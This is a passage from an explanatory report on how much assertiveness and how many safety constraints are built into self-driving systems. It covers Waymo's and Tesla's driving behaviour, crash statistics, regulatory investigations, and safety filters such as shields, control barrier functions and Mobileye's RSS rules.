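In the hardest scenarios, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than the better imitator. Across all scenarios it had slightly more failures, although the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. The combined method also drove more hesitantly.

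The planner trained with reinforcement learning alone was the most hesitant and, across all scenarios, the least safe. Its reward consisted only of penalties, so the car gained nothing by moving. In one example, it slowed down in a junction and another car hit it from behind. The simulator exaggerates this danger because the other cars replayed recorded movements and did not react. The combined planner had the same problem to a lesser degree. Among 40 failures of each planner, Lu and colleagues found 15 in which another road user ran into the combined planner because it was not where the human driver had been, compared with 6 for the better imitator.

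The researchers also tried rewarding progress. A small reward made the combined planner cover much more ground with little loss of safety, but a large one made it perform worse. Adjusting the weight of this one reward can therefore make a planner of this kind more assertive. Waymo does not mention such a weight in its 2025 account, or say whether its taxis use this method.

### A decision to drive more assertively

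Bindley (2025) interviewed residents and Waymo for the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, which made the change in driving style widely known. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

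Passengers and other drivers had complained that Waymos were too cautious. According to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro hacia una mayor agresividad*, the cars sometimes stood for minutes behind badly parked vehicles or hesitated too long before merging. One regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown after one got stuck behind a double-parked car. She now finds they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes alarm her by passing close to other cars.

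Other residents were less pleased. One man had just walked past the front of a waiting Waymo on a crosswalk when it began to accelerate. A driver saw two of them change lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so. At a four-way stop, another Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. In San Bruno, police stopped one for an illegal U-turn but could not fine it, because California law at the time did not allow officers to cite a car without a driver. (A law due to take effect in July 2026 makes the operating company liable, according to electrive.)

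These anecdotes do not establish how often the cars behaved this way before and after the change. They also mix assertive driving with rule-bending, which Waymo treats as separate. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said the company intended the cars to be more assertive but not to bend rules. The U-turn may have been a side effect of the new style or an unrelated error, such as a missed sign. Ludwick declined to discuss particular incidents.

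He defended some rule-breaking in principle, because rules can conflict. For example, a driver should not cross a double yellow line but also should not obstruct traffic. When a stopped delivery truck blocks the lane, a human would cross the line to get around it, and Waymos now do the same.

Waymo chose to make its cars more assertive for a stated commercial reason, so the change is not evidence that a policy becomes bolder by itself as it becomes more skilful, although better driving may have made the decision easier to justify. Sony AI's designers made a similar choice when they added a passing bonus because Gran Turismo Sophy tended to follow other cars rather than pass them. That reward is public, but Waymo has not explained whether it changed a reward, the training examples or a rule outside the model.

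### Tesla's selectable driving profiles

Tesla lets its customers decide part of how assertively their cars drive. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road and remains responsible. In October 2025 the company added a driving profile called "Mad Max". According to the release note, quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, it has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing "Hurry" profile. Tesla also offers a slow profile called "Sloth", according to Particle.news' *U.S. Auto Regulator Seeks Details on Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode*.

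The note describes how the profile drives, but not how Tesla trained it. Mad Max could be an input the network learned to respond to, like the reward weights in Gigaflow, or a looser set of speed and lane-change limits applied to a finished network. The difference matters for safety because a policy trained at higher speeds has experience of them, whereas raising a limit after training could put the policy in situations it has rarely encountered.

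Drivers soon reported that cars in Mad Max mode exceeded speed limits, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for information. The agency said the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws (Claims Journal, 2025).

NHTSA was already investigating traffic violations by FSD in about 2.9 million vehicles when owners began posting about Mad Max. The investigation began on October 7, more than a week before those posts, so the new profile did not prompt it (NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). The agency later raised its count from 58 incidents to at least 80, including some in which cars ran red lights or moved into oncoming traffic, and told Tesla to supply data by January 19, 2026 (32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla's FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*).

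Electrek reported that this investigation was still open when NHTSA escalated a separate one into how FSD handles poor visibility. The escalation, a step that often precedes a recall decision, came in March 2026, according to CarPro's *Feds Upgrade Probe Of Tesla Self-Driving System* (2026). It concerns what the cameras can see, not the driving profiles. The published violation totals are not broken down by profile, so they cannot show whether Mad Max is more dangerous than Hurry or Sloth.

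### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
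| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo takes data on its own crashes from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records for the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo also raises the human figure for "any injury", but not the other two.

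The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo's cars were in about 3 serious crashes over this distance, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which would still be large.

Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer of these reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. They point out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower rate does not show that a Waymo drives as well as a person can.

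The injury figures also look better because some of the cars are empty. Nearly half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. Across all driverless operators, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, attributes about 42% of the apparent gap in injuries per crash to empty cars. The airbag figures should depend less on whether anyone was on board.

The institute's data end before the robotaxis became more assertive, but Waymo's successive totals give a rough view of what happened afterwards. The table combines the figures EVMagz reported for June 2025 with those from Waymo's update at 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) and the latest comparison.

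| Miles covered | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 million (to June 2025) | 91% | 79% | – |
| 170 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| 220 million (to March 2026) | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| 271 million (to June 2026) | 95% | 82% | 82% |

Each row includes the miles in the rows above, which can hide a recent change, but about 65% of the distance in the last row dates from after June 2025. Assuming the human benchmark stayed the same, the cars had about 83% fewer airbag crashes than the benchmark over those later miles, slightly better than before. So the more assertive style did not cause a visible rise in crashes. It may still have made crashes more likely, because Waymo was also improving other parts of the software and adding new areas, which could have hidden the effect. Detecting it would require a comparison with equally up-to-date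 cars driving in the old style.

### Dangers of too much caution

Ludwick's argument was about traffic flow, but hesitant driving can also cause collisions. A car that stops where others expect it to continue may be hit from behind. This seemed to happen to early test cars in California. Jang cites a study of their crash reports from 2014 to 2017, in which most of the collisions involved another vehicle hitting the automated car from behind, usually when the automated car was stopped or nearly stopped.

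Waymo has still improved least on human drivers in front-to-rear crashes. By June 2026, its cars had been in 88 front-to-rear crashes that caused an injury, 48% fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers. They had been in 15 injury crashes at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected. Front-to-rear crashes therefore made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

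In most of these crashes, someone else probably hit the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second figure is based on only 13 crashes and is compatible with no difference, but it provides no evidence that people rear-end Waymos more often than they rear-end one another.

The uneven improvement could also have an explanation other than timidity. A car can avoid almost every collision with the vehicle ahead by keeping its distance and paying attention, but it has much less control over the driver behind. Many crashes in which the car is hit from behind would still happen even if its driving style were perfectly judged.

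Jang looked for signs of a braking problem in the more serious crashes of all driverless operators. If these cars often stopped without good reason, an unusually large share should have been stationary when another vehicle hit them. Among cars hit from behind, 52% of driverless cars were stationary, compared with 65% of human-driven cars. The driverless share was much higher than the human-driven share in sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way (65% compared with 6%) and in crashes where one vehicle turned into another's path (42% compared with 5%). The stationary driverless cars in these two types of crash may have been hesitating, but they may also have stopped to let passengers out or to avoid the crash.

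Stopping is most dangerous on a freeway. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, reports that a Tesla driver died in Mesa, Arizona, when the car was hit from behind while stopped on a freeway with driver assistance engaged. A similar death occurred in Florida a few weeks earlier. The cause of the Mesa stop is not public, and it may have had nothing to do with caution.

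### Failures to stop for school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymos that had failed to do so. The Austin, Texas, school district documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

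Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles that December. It had finished installing a corrected version on November 17. Waymo did not mention any collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

The correction did not end the violations. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified took place after the correction. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the inquiry is not a finding against the company, that the total number of incidents is not public and that Waymo reports no citations since March. Violations did not necessarily become more frequent per mile, because the fleet was driving far more by then. Its cumulative mileage nearly tripled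 between June 2025 and June 2026.

No published evidence suggests that the assertive style, which attracted attention in the same autumn, caused the defect. The defect let a car pass the bus after first slowing or stopping. Assertive driving might explain this, but the same thing would happen if the software stopped detecting the stop arm or treated the bus as an ordinary parked vehicle that it could go round. NHTSA's inquiry is meant to establish the cause of the later incidents.

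### Crash rate, rule-keeping and courtesy

The violations barely affected Waymo's crash record, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds miles and no crash. If, for illustration, one violation in a hundred injured a child, the risk would be appalling, yet 25 violations would still have a 78% chance of injuring nobody. The rule exists because the danger is severe and hard to see coming, but it is also rare, which makes it hard to detect in crash statistics.

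Courtesy can move independently of both crashes and rule-keeping, as some of the manoeuvres in San Francisco show.

| Behaviour | Traffic rules | Likely effect on crashes | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always letting the other car go first at a four-way stop | Usually kept | Small | Pleases one driver and delays those behind |
| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck | One broken so as to keep another | Some risk from oncoming traffic | Frees the cars behind |
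| Rolling through a stop sign on an empty street | Broken | Small if the street really is empty | Saves time for anyone behind |
| Accelerating as soon as a pedestrian has passed | Depends on local law | Small unless the pedestrian turns back | Frightens the pedestrian |
| Passing a stopped school bus | Broken | Rare but potentially fatal | Endangers children |

More assertive driving can therefore improve one of these measures and worsen another. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she does not want to sit behind a Waymo making a full stop on a quiet street, but does not entirely trust the car to judge when skipping the stop would be safe. Waymo says its cars always aim to stop fully. Its published comparison with human drivers counts crashes, so it does not measure how often the cars make a full stop.

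## How hard safety layers work and what they cost

Passing a stopped school bus seldom injures anyone, so a policy could do it many times before its reward reflected the danger. Engineers often add a safety layer for rare dangers like this. The layer changes the policy's commands only when they fail its check, unlike AlphaStar's action cap, which applied in every situation.

### Why reward struggles with very rare accidents

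In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance and self-driving technology company, gave a mathematical reason for keeping safety outside the learned policy.

One example is a car that learns to overtake. A drive without an accident earns between −1 and 1 points, depending on how well the car overtakes, and an accident loses r points. If a drive ends in an accident with probability p, accidents lower the expected reward by p × r. A reckless driver might gain about 1 point by completing more overtakes, so p × r must be at least about 1 to discourage recklessness, which means r must be at least about 1/p. To hold accidents to one in a billion drives, the penalty would have to be at least about a billion points.

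A penalty that large makes the return extremely noisy. The variance, which measures how widely returns scatter, is about

p × r²,

or 10⁻⁹ × (10⁹)², which is a billion. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 32,000 points, although the best and worst accident-free drives differ by only 2. To estimate the expected return to within about 0.1 points, the learning algorithm would need some 100 billion drives.

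A billion drives would include one accident on average, but there would be a 37% chance of no accidents, and the reckless policy would then look better than the careful one. Even in Gigaflow's 83 million hours of training, an accident with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour would have had only about an 8% chance of happening.

### Practising on dangerous scenes

The argument assumes that a policy practises on ordinary drives and learns about accidents only by having them. A simulator can change both.

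Suppose a danger arises on one trip in a million, and a careless policy that meets it crashes one time in a thousand. Its chance of crashing on any given trip is one in a billion. If every training episode starts in the dangerous scene, the policy crashes about once in a thousand episodes. A penalty of 1,000 points is then enough to cancel a 1-point gain from carelessness, and the variance drops from a billion to about a thousand.

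Liu and Feng (2022) analysed this effect more generally in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. They show that, under a simplifying assumption, if only a share ρ of the data is useful for learning about safety, learning from all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance of learning from the useful part. If one moment in a million is useful, the variance is at least a million times as large. They add that the useful part must include near misses as well as crashes, so that the algorithm can compare what worked with what failed. Gigaflow uses a rough version of the same idea when it discards uneventful actions.

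But somebody has to know which scenes are dangerous. Liu and Feng also warn that the statistical correction for oversampling can become much less reliable as a scene grows more complex, so most tests that use it cover short scenes with few road users. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a simulator may predict one policy's accident rate perfectly and still be wrong about the next. If the new policy occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers, the simulator may not include their reaction.

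Penalties for getting too close to danger also help, because the policy gets feedback at every step instead of only after a crash. *CBF-RL* tested this with a simulated point-sized robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. With an ordinary reward, which penalized collisions only when they happened, the robot succeeded in 51.4% of 1,000 random layouts. With an added penalty for unsafe approach speeds, it succeeded in 91.9%. It still failed in about one layout out of 12, which is far from a rate of one accident in a billion.

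The variance argument is a good reason not to rely on reward from ordinary driving, but it doesn't prove that learning cannot deal with rare dangers. It also applies to testing, since nobody can confirm a one-in-a-billion accident rate by driving, with or without a safety layer. A layer with simple rules has the advantage that engineers can prove things about it, provided their assumptions hold.

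### Shields

A shield prevents a policy from choosing actions that could lead to a forbidden state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) set out the basic method. Designers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen, and supply a simplified model of the surroundings. A program then builds the shield from the rule and the model.

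*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the process on a grid where an agent can slip into lava:

1. The program calculates the risk of every action in every position.
2. It marks as forbidden any action whose risk exceeds a threshold.
3. At each step, the policy chooses among the actions that remain.

The researchers tried thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. The threshold sets how far the agent has to stay from the lava, so here the designers choose the safety margin directly. With either threshold, the shielded agent seldom fell in. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

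Other shields let the policy choose freely and replace an unsafe choice with a fallback that is proven safe. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that these shields usually intervene only when the policy is about to do something unsafe, and that the fallback may then be a poor way to complete the task. Every shield also needs a model of which actions are dangerous, which the 2017 paper calls the main downside of its approach.

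### Control barrier functions

A grid has a limited number of positions, but a car's speed and position vary continuously. For such systems, engineers often use a control barrier function, h, which measures how far the system is from danger. It is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h may fall quickly. Close to danger it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

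For a robot driving towards a wall, h can be its distance d from the wall. This distance shrinks at the robot's speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αd. If α is 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at up to 10 metres per second when it is 20 metres away, 5 at 10 metres and 0.5 at 1 metre. At 10 metres, the filter reduces a command of 8 metres per second to 5, the nearest permitted speed, but leaves a command of 3 unchanged.

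This version assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, which could be fatal for a car. At 40 metres the rule permits 20 metres per second, but a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop from that speed. It would hit the wall at about 9 metres per second, having obeyed the rule until the moment it needed to slow down. A suitable barrier for this car subtracts the stopping distance, so that h = d − v²/8. (*CBF-RL* uses the simple version for a walking humanoid, whose speeds are much lower.)

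### Switching to a trusted controller

In runtime assurance, a backup controller takes over from the main one when necessary. The X-62A's safety trips are based on this approach. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the backup as verified in advance. Agile But Safe follows the same pattern, although its backup was a learned policy.

The system has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the machine safe. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) gives a typical rule. At each step, the system predicts the state the policy's action would lead to. If the backup could keep the machine safe from that state, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately. Because the system accepts only actions that lead to states the backup can handle, the backup can always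 keep the machine safe when it takes over.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of making that prediction for a simulated car that had to avoid walls and pillars. One simulated the proposed action followed by the backup's response, and approved the action only if the car came safely to a stop. No violations occurred during training with this method, in five runs of each of two tasks. The other used a neural network to predict whether the action was safe. The network was occasionally wrong, so some violations occurred, though fewer than without a filter.

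The stricter check requires a final state that is certainly safe. Standing still was safe for the simulated car, but it would not be for a car on a freeway or a humanoid robot in mid-stride.

### Mobileye's distance rule

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors designed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to turn the legal duty to drive with reasonable care into formulas. It has five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident. It does not promise that the car will never be in one, since a car hemmed in on all sides cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it.

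The first rule requires a following car to keep a gap of at least

v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f.

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst plausible case. The front car brakes at b_f, the hardest braking it might use. The rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds, then brakes at b_r, the weakest braking it is guaranteed to use. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

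Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. Before it responds, the rear car could cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the required gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or 40.4 metres. If the designers assume the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the required gap is 22.0 metres.

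The table also shows how many cars per hour one lane could carry if each car were 5 metres long and kept exactly this gap.

| Rear car's guaranteed braking | Front car's hardest braking | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |
| 6 m/s² | Stops instantly | 47.0 m | 1,380 |

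The layer's caution therefore depends heavily on what its designers assume. If they assume braking of 6 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4, a car that keeps the 22-metre gap can hit the stationary car in front at about 12 metres per second (44 km/h), even though it followed the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should help set these assumed values, which could differ for robotic and human drivers and for wet or icy roads.

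When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to respond within ρ seconds and then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A car that does this will provably never hit the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_f. The proof does not depend on how the rear car makes its other decisions, so the rule can also check a learned planner.

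### Learned planners with a separate check

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2016) split a driving system into a learned part and a conventional planner. The learned part chooses what they call "Desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to go before or after each nearby car. The planner then searches for the path over the next second that best fits these choices, rejecting any path that leaves the road or comes too close to another car's predicted position.

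The paper demonstrates the design in a simulated double merge, where cars enter from both sides and many have to cross to the other side. The learned part can be as assertive as its reward makes it, but it can only propose a manoeuvre. The safety guarantee still depends on predicting other drivers correctly, because the planner keeps the car away from their predicted positions. The paper calls the test a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it used proprietary software and data.

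In Waymo's robotaxis, the driving model similarly proposes paths and a validation layer checks them. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), the layer compares each path with physical limits and traffic laws and acts as "a hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Waymo calls this layer a "separate, AI-based safety system" that incorporates techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is not simply a set of hand-written rules. It can apparently overrule the driving model, but a learned check does not come with the kind of proof that RSS offers. According to Waymo's December 2025 account, besides the numbers that its networks pass to one another, the model produces explicit descriptions of objects and road features, which allow the car to validate a path as it drives.

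Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems", in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands, cannot meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios noted that the standards Waymo promotes also favour a company with Waymo's long head start. Waymo's account does not compare its cars' crash rates with and without the layer, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the cars' good record is due to the layer.

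### Policies that come to depend on a filter

Engineers can add a filter after training or train the policy with the filter in place. *CBF-RL* used the same point-sized robot to measure how much a policy trained with a filter depends on it.

| Training | Success with the filter running | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and warning penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
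| Warning penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter but no warning penalty had almost perfect results while the filter was on. When the researchers switched the filter off, the policy did worse than one that had never had a filter.

This is partly because of how training records actions. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, note that algorithms such as PPO have to record the action the policy proposed, even when the filter carried out a different one, so the data pairs a dangerous proposal with a safe result. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) similarly observes that a shielded driver never receives the collision penalty because it never collides.

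One remedy is to penalize corrections during training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the proposed and corrected commands, so larger corrections lower the reward more. *CBF-RL*'s warning penalty includes a similar term. With this penalty, switching off the filter lowered performance by only about 6 percentage points.

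A policy can safely depend on a filter while the filter runs correctly, and some designers accept this dependence deliberately. *FAITH* (2026) puts no safety term in the policy's reward and leaves safety to a filter that stays in place after training. If that filter malfunctions, nothing else keeps the policy from acting unsafely.

### Filters added after training

Adding a filter only after training avoids this dependence but can make the policy worse at its task. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had a small real drone follow a path, a controller trained without the filter followed it poorly once the filter was running, while one trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately. A policy trained without a filter may keep pushing the machine toward a limit while the filter keeps pushing it back, causing a jerky back-and-forth motion that engineers call chattering.

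Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, compared the two approaches in a game between simulated four-legged robots. An attacker tries to reach a line before time runs out, and a defender tries to stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They trained four kinds of policy without a filter, then tested each with and without one. A fifth policy used the same filter in both training and testing. Each figure comes from 31,200 games against all the methods.

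| How training discouraged violations | Games won, no filter | Games won, with filter | Games without a violation, no filter | Games without a violation, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the episode | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Penalty in the reward | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Limit on violations (CPO) | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Limit with an adjustable penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
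| Filter present in training | – | 77.5% | – | 87.9% |

Adding the filter after training usually made the robots safer, but three of the four policies won fewer games. In a second game, where both robots attacked, adding it after training raised the share of games without a violation by 3 to 22 percentage points and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. The best of these policies won 53.5% of those games, while the policy trained with the filter won 76.5%. Wu and colleagues explain that the policies trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so it interrupted them often.

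They then tested the policies on a real robot against a person. The policy trained with the filter reached the line in 7 of 10 attacks and committed no violation in 8. In defence, a CPO policy committed no violations but never stopped the attacker, because it wandered passively across the field. With ten trials per role, small differences mean little.

These experiments fit a theorem that Oh and colleagues proved. If a filter blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones, and the policy both trains and operates with it, the best policy under the filter performs as well as the best policy that never breaks the safety rules. The theorem does not compare this performance with that of a policy free to take risks, so obeying the rules can still lower performance. No real filter is perfect, either. The one in Wu and colleagues' experiment was a neural approximation, and even the policy trained with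 it committed violations in about 12% of attack-and-defence games.

### Needless interventions

A filter that blocks safe actions slows a machine or stops it. In Agile But Safe, for instance, the recovery switch prevented many collisions but left the robot stuck more often.

False alarms matter most in systems that make many checks. If a car's safety layer checked ten paths a second and wrongly rejected one safe path in a million, the car would brake for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, this would happen more than 1,000 times a day, sometimes with another vehicle close behind. The designers could make the layer less sensitive, but it would miss more real dangers.

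Sometimes a safety layer intervenes on most steps. In one pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), it did so on 80.6% of steps, and the system behaved much like a conventional controller. That system may well be safe, but its record provides little information about the learned policy.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes using a monitor to estimate how far the policy can be trusted on its current input, and having the safety filter intervene less when confidence is high. This could reduce needless braking, but it would also reduce supervision when the policy is confident and wrong, which is when supervision is most needed.

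### Wrong models and shared sensors

A filter can also fail unnoticed because its model of the machine is poor. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a barrier filter on several simulated systems. The filter kept a drone above its minimum altitude, but it never enforced the speed limit on two walking and running robots. Its allowance for model errors was so large for those robots that its conditions no longer ruled anything out, and it ran throughout training without having any effect.

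A sensing error can make the planner and the safety layer fail together. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can repeat the planner's mistake if both use the same faulty camera images, map or internal representation.

Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 hours, and the safety layer misses one dangerous path in 10,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once in a billion hours. But if 1% of the dangerous paths come from sensing errors that cause both to fail, one gets through about every 10 million hours, 100 times as often.

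When parts fail independently, engineers can therefore get around the rare-accident problem by testing each part at failure rates they can measure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply this reasoning to sensing in their 2017 paper. They want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect any object, and they estimate that validation would then take about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion.

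Waymo describes its validation layer as independent, but its December 2025 account suggests that the layer may not be fully separate. The same part of the model that generates paths also produces signals for checking them, using the same processed sensor data. The layer may have other inputs that Waymo has not described. It checks paths against traffic laws, but it evidently did not stop every Waymo from passing a school bus. If the sensing system had failed to recognize a bus's stop arm, a layer that relied on the same data would have had no basis for rejecting the path.
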